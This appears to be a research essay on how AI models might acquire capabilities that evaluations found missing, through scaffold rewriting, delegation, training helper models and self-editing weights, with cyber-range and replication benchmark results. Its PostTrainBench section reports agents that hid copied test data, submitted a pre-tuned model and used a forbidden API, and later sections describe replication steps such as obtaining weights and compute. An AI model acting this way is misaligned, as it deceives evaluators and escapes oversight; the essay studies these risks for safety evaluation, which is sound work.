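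The jump from 20% to 50% is weaker evidence of hidden danger than it appears. On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed and the benchmark's staff had checked, so an evaluator using that human-made scaffold would already have seen a score near 50%. The model had done elicitation work that a good evaluator could have done. The Polyglot result is stronger in this respect, because the best agent far surpassed Aider, a coding agent that people had developed against that benchmark for over a year. But o3-mini took the Polyglot tests while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the scaffold, so one model was improving another's software. A run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks and a lot of money, and the researchers supplied the tests, the archive and the instruction to improve.

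The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the step that turned a log of failures into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable and ran the system five times, again with frozen models. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. On a task of writing reward functions for training a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The agents built up a store of facts about the simulator, such as which variables it recognised, and stopped producing functions that failed to run. They also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance.

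On a third task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the score rose from 0 to 0.710. The starting agent had scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. A version of the system that could not improve its own editing procedure scored a median of 0 on this task and 0.213 on the robot task. The researchers then applied the improved procedures to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original procedure had a median gain of zero there after 50 attempts, but the improved procedures produced substantially better graders. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues caution that these results come from fixed benchmarks and do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement.

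An agent's current score can be a poor guide to how much it could improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine called the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its designers found that an agent's benchmark performance does not match its potential for self-improvement, so their system guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. This finding is consistent with the history of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, in which the score twice fell below the parent's before a later version outscored every predecessor. An evaluator who sees a self-modification make an agent worse therefore cannot conclude that the agent has reached its limit.

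A capable model may also need less help with the process. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) fix the objective, the budget and the evaluation, but let a frontier model decide what evidence to collect, what to revise and when to stop. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) reports that this approach beat prescribed procedures with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. Similarly, Glazunov and Brand's scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's scores but barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. One model's failure to repair itself is therefore only weak evidence that a more capable successor would also fail.

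### Handing part of the work to another model

A model that is bad at one step of a task may be able to send that step to a model that is good at it. In the invented ten-step task, a model with two weak steps had a 0.17% chance of success. If it hands those two steps to a specialist model that succeeds at each 95% of the time, the chance of completing the task rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The specialist may be bad at the other eight steps, in which case testing each model alone would suggest that neither can do the task.

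The model first has to recognise which steps it is bad at. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes several systems built to do this. One learns when it needs an outside tool rather than its own reasoning alone. Another chooses a specialist agent based on a record of past performance and an assessment of the new task.

Help from other models has limits when they all attempt the whole task. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best of several agents' answers matches the ceiling of the best single agent but cannot exceed it. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In their tests, 30 agents built from two Claude models attempted 55 coding tasks. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks, and there was at least one task that none of them solved. A model may therefore gain little by consulting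 copies of itself, though the researchers did not test a mixture of models from different developers. Their proof also does not cover the ten-step example, where the models combine parts of an answer.

A model that borrows an ability from another system normally loses it when it loses access to that system, unless it learns from the system's answers and keeps what it learned. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts learning from a teacher model as self-improvement if the process runs without continuing human supervision. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks when such a learner no longer needs its teacher.

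One of Lu's examples shows why a few correct answers don't settle this. A teacher sorts whole numbers by a hidden rule that depends on their last three binary digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes. Two rules fit all three answers. Under one, the answer is yes when the last two digits differ, and under the other, it is yes when the third digit from the right is 1. The rules disagree about the number 1, so a learner that stopped asking at this point might have kept the wrong rule. If it asks about 1 instead of 6, only one rule of the permitted kind fits the answers, and the learner can then sort any number without the teacher.

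Lu's guarantee requires a known family of rules and a teacher that is always right, and few real tasks have either. A model can still learn enough to be dangerous without it. In Lu's experiments, some learners reached an error rate below 2% but still got rare inputs wrong. An evaluator who cuts off access to a second model should therefore test what the first model can still do, because it may have kept a usable but imperfect version of the skill.

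### When do the gains run out?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a criterion for whether self-improvement must level off. It depends on the reachable set, which is everything a model can accomplish with its present weights and scaffold. (They define it more narrowly for coding, as the set of changes an agent can make to a program.) Suppose an agent revises its work in rounds, and a quality score measures the result. Write *V*₀ for the score at the start, *B* for the highest score in the reachable set, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on for the gain in each round. If no round makes the work worse, then

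*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀

If the agent starts at 0.6 and the best it can reach is 0.9, its gains can total at most 0.3. It can therefore gain 0.05 or more in at most six rounds, and its gains must eventually approach zero.

Every round can keep gaining at least 0.05 only if the ceiling keeps rising, which requires the reachable set to keep growing. But growth doesn't guarantee gains of that size. If one new tool adds 0.1, the next 0.05, the next 0.025 and so on by halves, the set keeps growing but the total gain never passes 0.2. Gains of at least 0.05 per round could go on forever only on a measure with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. On a test scored out of 100%, gains must eventually shrink, whatever happens to the scaffold.

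The mathematics is simple, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say so. Its relevance to frozen models rests on two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set while the weights stay the same.
- The weights still impose a final ceiling, which no scaffold the model can construct will exceed.

A coding agent held up by a flaky test illustrates the first assumption. The test sometimes fails even when the code is right, so the agent can't tell whether a proposed fix works. It writes a small script that isolates the test, which lets it check fixes it couldn't confirm before. It keeps the script for later rounds, so the reachable set has grown while the weights have stayed the same.

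This case is hypothetical, but the conditions for it are common. Inspect, the evaluation software published by UK AISI, includes an agent that can run commands and Python programs in an isolated environment. Inspect records the scaffold as part of the set-up, but not whether the reachable set grew during a run. Recording that growth would be hard because the boundary of the set is unclear. For example, writing a test for a program is ordinary reasoning about the code, but running the test can work like acquiring a new tool.

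The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Skill∞* make the first assumption plausible but don't establish it, because a higher pass rate can just mean that an agent solves the same kinds of task more reliably. The 19 previously unsolved tasks in *Skill∞* are better evidence, though a task can go unsolved because success is rare, not impossible.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues collected two datasets. In the first, agents running two Claude models spent up to four rounds on each of 55 problems from a version of SWE-bench. After each round, the researchers ran the project's tests and calculated how much the agent's best score so far had improved on average.

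| Model | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 | Gain in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet (stronger) | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrank as the criterion predicts for a fixed reachable set, but they could have shrunk even if the set were not fixed. A solved task adds zero to every later average gain, and the tasks that remain are harder. The software also stopped working on each task once it passed, so the effect of further revision is unknown.

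The second set covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code altered fell as the session went on. The researchers found a decline of the same shape in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. The decline may just reflect how people and models edit code, making large changes first and polishing later. The researchers also expected a more capable model to keep more of what it wrote, but found no difference between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet.

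Neither data set tests the central hypothesis that a model can enlarge its reachable set by rewriting its scaffold. A test would require holding the model fixed and varying the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specified this experiment but did not run it, and they did not measure the final ceiling either.

### What frozen weights assure an evaluator

Proof that a model's weights have not changed rules out further training of that model as a source of new abilities. If the second assumption is right, it also means that the model will eventually stop gaining abilities by building its own scaffolds. Nobody has measured this limit for any model, and it may be well above the threshold for a dangerous capability.

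The ten-step task shows that an eventual limit on self-improvement may do little to support an inability argument. Suppose the model repairs both weak steps, which raises its chance of success to 42%, and then never improves again. Its gains have fallen to zero under frozen weights, as the criterion requires, but the negative result became misleading once the model made the second repair. The criterion was meant to test whether self-improvement could run away, but one or two ordinary improvements can be enough to make an inability argument fail.

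A fixed reachable set would not make the negative result sound either, because evaluators may not have found everything in it.

The second assumption also covers only what the model builds around itself. If the model can call another company's model, the limit on what the whole system can do also depends on that other model, which the company may replace with a better one without telling anybody. The system could then do something new even if the developer showed that its own weights and scaffold had not changed since the test. Lu's theory likewise counts outside help among the resources that determine what a system can compute.

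Frozen weights make a capability gain easier to undo, because the model's notes, tools and scaffold changes are all in files. A developer can delete them and restore the version that evaluators tested. This works if the agent has saved nothing elsewhere and has access to the same documents and outside models as before. A developer who relies on a negative result has to control these files, documents and outside models as well as the weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that developers mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a change to a tool or a memory store may not prompt one.

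## What can a model acquire by training itself or another model?

Training changes a model's weights, so it can take a model past any limit its old weights imposed. Until recently engineers did this work, but agents can now do much of it. They can find data, write the training code, run the job and test the result. Almost all the evidence comes from agents that trained small open models, whose weights anyone can download.

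### The training loop

An agent finds something a model can't do, gathers or makes examples of it, trains the model on them, tests the new version on tasks it hasn't seen, and keeps that version only if it does better. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which the agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had ten hours to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. Gemma-3-4B is a small Google base model, meaning it had not yet had any post-training.

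1. **Find the gap.** The agent ran the supplied test on 20 problems. Gemma solved none.
2. **Gather data.** It searched the web for a public collection of coding examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test problems.
3. **Train.** It started with about 203,000 examples. The job was 38% complete after almost six hours when it timed out, so the agent cut the set to 20,000 and started again.
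4. **Check.** The new version would not load because a file was missing. The agent downloaded the file, and the model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
5. **Keep or discard.** With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more, on 30,000 examples. This version solved 37.3%, and the agent submitted it.

The agent's own use of Claude cost $4.62, and the hardware cost at most about $30.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar cycle in their survey but reserve the term "self-improvement" for processes in which each round builds on the last, whereas an inability argument can fail after a single round.

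### Itself, a helper or a successor

An agent can use this loop to change its own weights, train a helper that it calls as a tool, or train a successor that takes over its work.

| What the agent trains | What it needs | Possible without access to its own weights? | Effect on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Its own weights and hardware large enough to change them | No | Its weights change, and it may lose other abilities |
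| A helper | An open model, training data and computing power | Yes | Its weights stay the same, but it has a new tool |
| A successor | A model to start from, training data and computing power | Yes, if it starts from another model | None, but a different model now does the work |

A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and neither does an agent the customer runs on that model. The agent cannot train itself unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service. It can still download an open model, rent a processor and train that model as a helper.

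*Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an agent that needs only a written description of a task to train a model for it. The agent chooses a small model and fine-tunes it on examples, which a stronger model such as GPT-4.1 writes if no public data exist. In *AdaRSI* (2026), an agent controls a robot by calling a separate model that turns instructions into movements. The agent fine-tunes a specialist version of that model on data it has accepted, then uses the specialist for chosen parts of a job and the original for the rest.

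In the invented ten-step task, a specialist model handled the two weak steps. If no suitable specialist exists, an agent may be able to train one, given examples of those steps and a way to score attempts at them.

### Ten hours on one processor

Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well agents can train other models. In each run, an agent had ten hours to improve one of four base models, which had between 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, on one of seven benchmarks. The agent had internet access and a single H100 GPU, but no starter code or data.

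The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, tripled the base models' average score, but the tripled score was less than half the average for the versions that the models' makers had tuned. The second column below shows the base models' scores when the researchers put a few worked examples in a plain prompt, without any training.

| Benchmark | Base models, standard prompt | Base models, plain prompt with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Tuned by their makers |
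|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
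| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The best agent's training clearly beat a better prompt on only one benchmark, function calling, which tests whether a model can write a correctly formatted command for another program. On the others, ten hours of training did about as well as a few examples in the prompt, or worse. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail by putting an answer in the wrong format, which simple fine-tuning fixes. They expect that an agent could reach an average score of around 30 this way, and that much higher scores will require harder methods. Most of the gain on PostTrainBench is therefore closer to elicitation than to a new ability.

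Agents did better when they focused on one narrow skill. Gemma-3-4B scored 89% on function calling after OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained it, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. SmolLM3-3B scored 91% after an agent trained it, compared with 84% for its maker's version. The makers had far more computing power but were training for many skills, so they may have had little reason to perfect this one.

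The score also depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 in OpenAI's scaffold but 7.7 in an open-source one, barely above the untrained models. An evaluator who had tried only the open-source scaffold would have concluded that the model could not train other models.

### How the agents cheated

PostTrainBench forbade agents from training on test questions or submitting any model other than the one provided. A language model checked each run, and a run that broke the rules got the base model's score. In one set of runs, the checker raised 23 flags for contaminated training data against five agents. Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, had 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

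Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed repeatedly to train one model and then submitted a version that the model's maker had already tuned. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid API. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of its context by then.

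Memorising test answers raises a model's score without giving it a useful ability, so undetected copying would make agents look better at training than they are. This is a particular concern for the function-calling results, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on that benchmark's test data and the automatic judge may have missed some cases. Downloading a better model or buying examples from one also breaks a benchmark's rules, but in deployment either can be an effective way to gain an ability, and takes fewer resources than training from scratch.

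### Better tools and a larger budget

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents a toolkit that packaged what human engineers know about post-training. It required the agent to plan each round, check its data against the format of the test, use a fixed training program, look at 15 random answers after each evaluation, and log what it had tried. On PostTrainBench, this raised the average for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 23.21 to 26.94. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.13 to 19.58. (These runs used an H20, a different processor, so the scores don't compare exactly with the originals.)

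The gain for GPT-5.4 is modest. When Rank and colleagues ran the model three times, its average had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. People also supplied the know-how, so the result is mainly evidence that a better set-up brings out more of an agent's ability to train models.

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the toolkit in turn, using one of the four base models. The agent scored 32.6 with the full toolkit and 26.7 with none of it. Without the record-keeping and planning tools, it scored 24.1, because it lost track of which version it was testing and which fixes had worked. Even with the full toolkit, the agent kept only seven improvements after sending trained models for testing 111 times.

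A much larger budget produced a much stronger model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 work as a team for 104 hours, with eight processors each. The agents had to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, at mathematics, logic, coding, general knowledge, following instructions and acting over many steps. They could not call or download a stronger model, and nobody gave them research advice.

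The agents could see their scores on one set of six tests. The researchers kept a second set, with different questions on the same six abilities, and never told the agents it existed.

| Model | Tests the agents could see | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' version | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's tuned version (Instruct-2507) | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Alibaba's reasoning version (Thinking-2507) | 80.5 | 63.0 |

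The agents' version matched the first of Alibaba's versions to within the margin of error, but did not match the reasoning version. The gain carried over to the hidden tests, so memorised questions cannot explain it. Although the two averages matched, the agents' version led by about 8 points on multi-step action and trailed by about 15 on logic in the hidden tests.

In the run record, one agent diagnosed why its model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Reinforcement learning had not helped because the model produced its practice answers with some randomness, and those answers rarely looped. During the test, the model mostly picked the likeliest word each time. The agent changed the training so that a quarter of the practice answers used the test's method. Loops in a small check fell from 86 to 18, and the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Within hours, the other three agents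 had copied the change.

The result depended partly on work by other people and models. Zhou and colleagues provided starter code, which raised the model to 36.4 on the visible tests before the agents did any research. The agents had no teacher model to call, but all four chose as their main source of data the same public collection of reasoning examples, which its publisher had made with a stronger model. The agents rarely checked whether the answers in their data were right.

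The work cost about $11,800, of which about $10,800 was for processors. Most of the improvement came on the first day, and the last six points cost about $8,000. *Athanor* covers a single campaign, so it doesn't show how often another team of agents would do as well.

### An agent that writes weights directly

Training gradually adjusts a model's weights until its answers improve. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026), Rivadeneira Quintero instead had an agent work out what the new weights should be and write them in. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and mainly modified Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small Alibaba model.

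The agent added small computing units to the model's existing layers. Each group formed a module for one task, with a gate that output zero unless the prompt had the expected form. The agent could examine the weights freely but run the model only 50 times, with up to 512 prompts each time. The combined model had modules for exact multiplication and six of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles.

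On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 19.95 to 41.05. A Qwen model with over four times as many weights scores about 35. The entire gain came from the six tasks with a module, where the modules added 21.10 of a possible 21.37 points. Rivadeneira Quintero compared the model with modules to the original model at the same numerical precision and found no change on the other 18 tasks, on 15,845 questions from five other tests, or in word predictions on a large sample of Wikipedia text.

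Before the official sessions, he fixed the practice, validation and test questions, the hypotheses, the rules for success and many of the sentences that would report each outcome. He recorded digital fingerprints of these files and later timestamped them in the Bitcoin blockchain so that others could check their dates. He tested each finished module once on the sealed questions. These steps make it hard to choose a favourable result afterwards. He weakened this safeguard somewhat by making about 30 dated amendments, two of them after the computation they governed had run, though before anyone had read the results.

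The new skills are very narrow. In one of the six tasks, people in a chain accuse each other of lying or vouch for each other, and the model must say whether the last one tells the truth. The module counts the words for lying and answers yes if the number is even, which works because every question follows the same template. When he rewrote the questions in ways he had announced to the agents, most modules kept their accuracy, but the worst fell to 76.8% on one task. The instructions always specified what to compute, and for some tasks they included a design that had worked before. Five of the 50 sessions on these tasks and multiplication produced no module within 12 hours, and four of the 45 finished modules had small side effects.

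The experiment still separates a missing ability from a hidden one unusually well. One task is to track who holds which object after a series of swaps. Qwen scored about the same as chance even when the prompt explained the method and told it to reason step by step. An evaluator would have correctly concluded that the model couldn't do the task, yet an agent added the ability within hours. But a short program can also solve these puzzles, so a model that could run code would have had an easier way to gain the same skill.

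A larger model can make a change of this kind to itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and a record of its mistakes on mathematics problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The original model had sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence until it hit the length limit. Fewer answers hit that limit after the edit, so the edit probably let the model use an ability it already had.

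In five of the first eight sessions under this procedure, the model withdrew its edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other. Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues report the clearest case of a model improving itself through access to its own weights, though people set up the session and the tests.

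### Updates driven by the model's output or the test input

A model can also produce the material for an update while fixed software carries it out. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. The software fine-tunes the model on these statements, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write statements of that kind.

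After this training, accuracy on such questions was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% when the model was fine-tuned on the passage alone. The model's own notes also worked better than notes written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to vary the examples of a visual puzzle and what settings to train with. 72.5% of its attempts led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it had practised making these choices and 0% without any update. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on only eight puzzles, all of which they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

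SEAL controls much less than an agent with a command line. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a model could in principle write any program to change itself, but that in both studies the model chose only training data and settings.

In test-time training, the material is the input itself, and the model need not decide anything. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) gives the basic form. As the model reads, it predicts each token from the one before, and the software adjusts the weights after each prediction:

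*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η*∇*ℓ*ₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁)

Here *W*ₜ is the weights after token *t*, and *ℓ*ₜ is the size of the error in predicting that token. The gradient ∇*ℓ*ₜ is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest, so the software moves the weights in the opposite direction, and *η* sets the size of the step. By the end of a long document, the weights hold some information about its contents.

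How long the change lasts depends on the software. The system in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) resets the weights for every document, so nothing carries over. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes other systems that turn a model's reasoning into a lasting memory, or that periodically move what it has learned from its context into its weights. For an evaluator, learning that is reset works much like reading, since the gain ends with the document. If the changes last, the deployed model gradually becomes different from the one the evaluator tested.

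### Forgetting

Repeated updates can cause catastrophic forgetting. A model stores many abilities in the same weights, so training that improves one can damage others. When Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL, the model got worse at questions about earlier passages as it updated itself on new ones.

Some training methods limit the damage to a model's other abilities. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, Ge (2026) left the original weights unchanged and trained separate add-ons called LoRA adapters, each for one kind of work. The agent switched between them during a task. On two invented coding tasks, this reduced the loss of other abilities by up to 18 times compared with using a single specialised adapter throughout. The gates in Rivadeneira Quintero's modules serve a similar purpose, because a module adds nothing when its gate is closed.

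Forgetting is most harmful when a model keeps overwriting its only copy of itself. It is much less harmful when an agent trains a helper, because a function-calling helper can lose the ability to write poetry without making the agent worse at anything. *Pioneer Agent* reflects this difference by requiring a check for lost abilities only when a model is already in use.

### From small models to frontier models

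These experiments support the limited claim that an agent built on a frontier model can carry out the whole training loop on a small open model when it has data, a processor and an automatic way to score the result. Developers can no longer assume that post-training requires a human team.

PostTrainBench, AutoTrainess and Athanor don't show that a frontier model could remove its own limitations this way, because they compare the trained models with the developers' own versions, not with the agents that did the training. A 4-billion-parameter model that has learned school mathematics probably adds nothing to what Opus 5.5 can already do. Training a helper model would count as self-repair only if the helper could do something its trainer can't do, or can't do nearly as reliably. The robot specialist in *AdaRSI* comes closer, because a language model can't move a robot arm on its own.

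Small base models also have easy gains that frontier models have mostly used up. Much of what agents achieved on PostTrainBench came from teaching models to follow instructions and format answers, which frontier models have already learned. The best training data in *Athanor* came from a stronger model, and a model at the frontier may have no stronger one to learn from. Cost is another obstacle, since the same campaign on a model 100 times larger would cost over $1 million in processor time if the price of each experiment rose in proportion to the number of weights.

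These differences weaken the case for broad self-improvement more than the case for narrow gains. A model's maker trains it for thousands of uses and may neglect, or deliberately avoid, the skill that a dangerous task requires. The function-calling results suggest that an agent aiming at one neglected skill can beat the maker with far less computing power. We don't know whether that holds for a dangerous skill, because none of these experiments involved one, and all of them used tests that a computer or another model could mark within minutes or hours. An agent can't repeat the loop hundreds of times if each attempt needs a laboratory or an expert's judgement, or if the missing ability is open-ended research.

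Securing a deployed agent's weights stops it from training itself but not from training another model to help it. To prevent the agent from training a helper, a developer has to restrict its downloads, computing power and spending.

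## Which missing capabilities are hardest for a model to acquire?

Models most easily acquire abilities that they can practise on a computer and that a program can score. The agents that trained small open models worked on abilities of this kind. Many dangerous tasks include at least one step that no program can score, such as growing living cells or winning over an audience. If an evaluation finds that a model can't do such a step, that finding is likely to stay true for longer.

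### What makes a gap resist repair

The most important obstacle to acquiring a capability is the lack of a quick way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A model learning to solve crosswords can check its answers to old ones against the published solutions within seconds. To learn to write clues that readers find witty, it must publish them and wait for letters, which may not explain what was wrong.

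Slow feedback limits how many times a model can try to acquire a missing capability. As a hypothetical example, suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. The model then needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt takes one minute, that takes five hours. If each takes three days, it takes about two and a half years, and in eight weeks the model can make only 18 attempts, with a 17% chance of success. More money can pay for parallel attempts, but then the model can't use the result of one to plan the next.

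A model that can't practise a skill may still learn it from examples, unless few exist because people keep the knowledge secret or never write it down. A shortage of dangerous examples may protect less than one would expect, because harmless ones can teach related skills. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an experiment in which Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned open models on a frontier model's answers about chemistry. The open models also gained dangerous chemistry skills, even though the frontier model had safeguards.

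Some capabilities require physical practice or the reactions of real people, which a model can't get from a command line. Others require computing power, money or accounts. Long, vaguely specified tasks are hard because the model may not know what a good result looks like, so it can't tell which of its many steps went wrong. A model may also fail to notice that it lacks a capability, as METR's agents often did in 2023.

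The table compares four domains on these points. Cells marked E are based on a test or trial, and cells marked R are based on reasoning.

| Possible obstacle | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow signal of success | No, a break-in works or fails (E) | Yes, laboratory steps take days (E) | Varies, from one conversation to an election (R) | Only for open-ended questions (E) |
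| Scarce data | No, public code is plentiful (R) | Partly, few texts convey hands-on skill (R) | Partly, few records show whose mind changed (R) | No, agents found public training data (E) |
| Physical practice or human reactions | Not in simulated networks (E) | Physical practice (E) | Human reactions (R) | Not for experiments on computers (E) |
| Computing power or accounts | A few hundred dollars per attack (E) | Materials and a laboratory (R) | An audience and a platform (R) | Processors and accounts (E) |
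| Long, vague work | Long, but with a clear goal (E) | Long, but with clear stages (E) | Lasting influence is hard to define (R) | A serious obstacle for open-ended questions (E) |
| Failure to notice the gap | Agents tested their own hypotheses (E) | Novices may miss bad advice (R) | A refusal may not reveal its cause (R) | Agents saw criticism but used it badly (E) |

### Cyberattacks on simulated networks

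UK AISI tests hacking ability in cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Early in 2026 it had two: The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on industrial control equipment. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None finished either range. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the newest models completed at most 3 of the 7 in Cooling Tower.

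In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished Cooling Tower, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The failure was weak evidence of the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the office-network part of the range. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

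Anthropic supplied the newer version, so the model did not acquire the missing capability on its own. The change still shows that a negative result in this domain can quickly become outdated, even when the model's name stays the same.

The size of the token budget also matters a lot. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress*, progress rose logarithmically with the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no extra skill from the person running the model. UK AISI found the same pattern in shorter, self-contained tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

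UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

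| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

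UK AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, says that the models tested hypotheses by experiment and "built or repaired their own tools". UK AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. This is good evidence that a frontier model can do the work that self-repair requires during a dangerous task, but it doesn't prove that the new tools gave the models an ability they had lacked. Proving that would require comparing runs with and without permission to build tools.

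The network was also easier to attack than a well-defended company's. No human defenders responded to the attack, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards too. These conditions limit what the result shows about real companies, but they matter less to the comparison between models, because UK AISI gave all three the same kind of task and only the oldest failed.

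### Computing power, money and accounts

A model that lacks the money or computing power to acquire a missing capability might try to obtain those resources. UK AISI's *RepliBench* tests this as part of autonomous replication, which it divides into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, installing them elsewhere, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the new machines. UK AISI ran seven frontier models on the benchmark's 20 families of tasks.

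The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest version of each was counted. The models were good at renting computers from a provider's website and at handling cryptocurrency. They were weaker at setting up copies that would last, and all of them failed a simulated identity check that required a selfie and a matching photograph of an identity card.

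UK AISI reasons that a model probably can't replicate by itself unless it can do all the component tasks. One missing component can therefore support an argument that a model can't replicate, but only while the model still lacks that component. The identity check was a poor component to rely on, because a model that can call an image generator doesn't need to learn to draw an identity card. UK AISI expected scores on the check to rise substantially because better image generators had come out after the test.

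The 60% success rate that UK AISI reported for self-replication in 2025 is an average, so it doesn't show whether models can now pass identity checks. UK AISI also used simulated payment and cloud services where it could, and real providers may be more or less strict.

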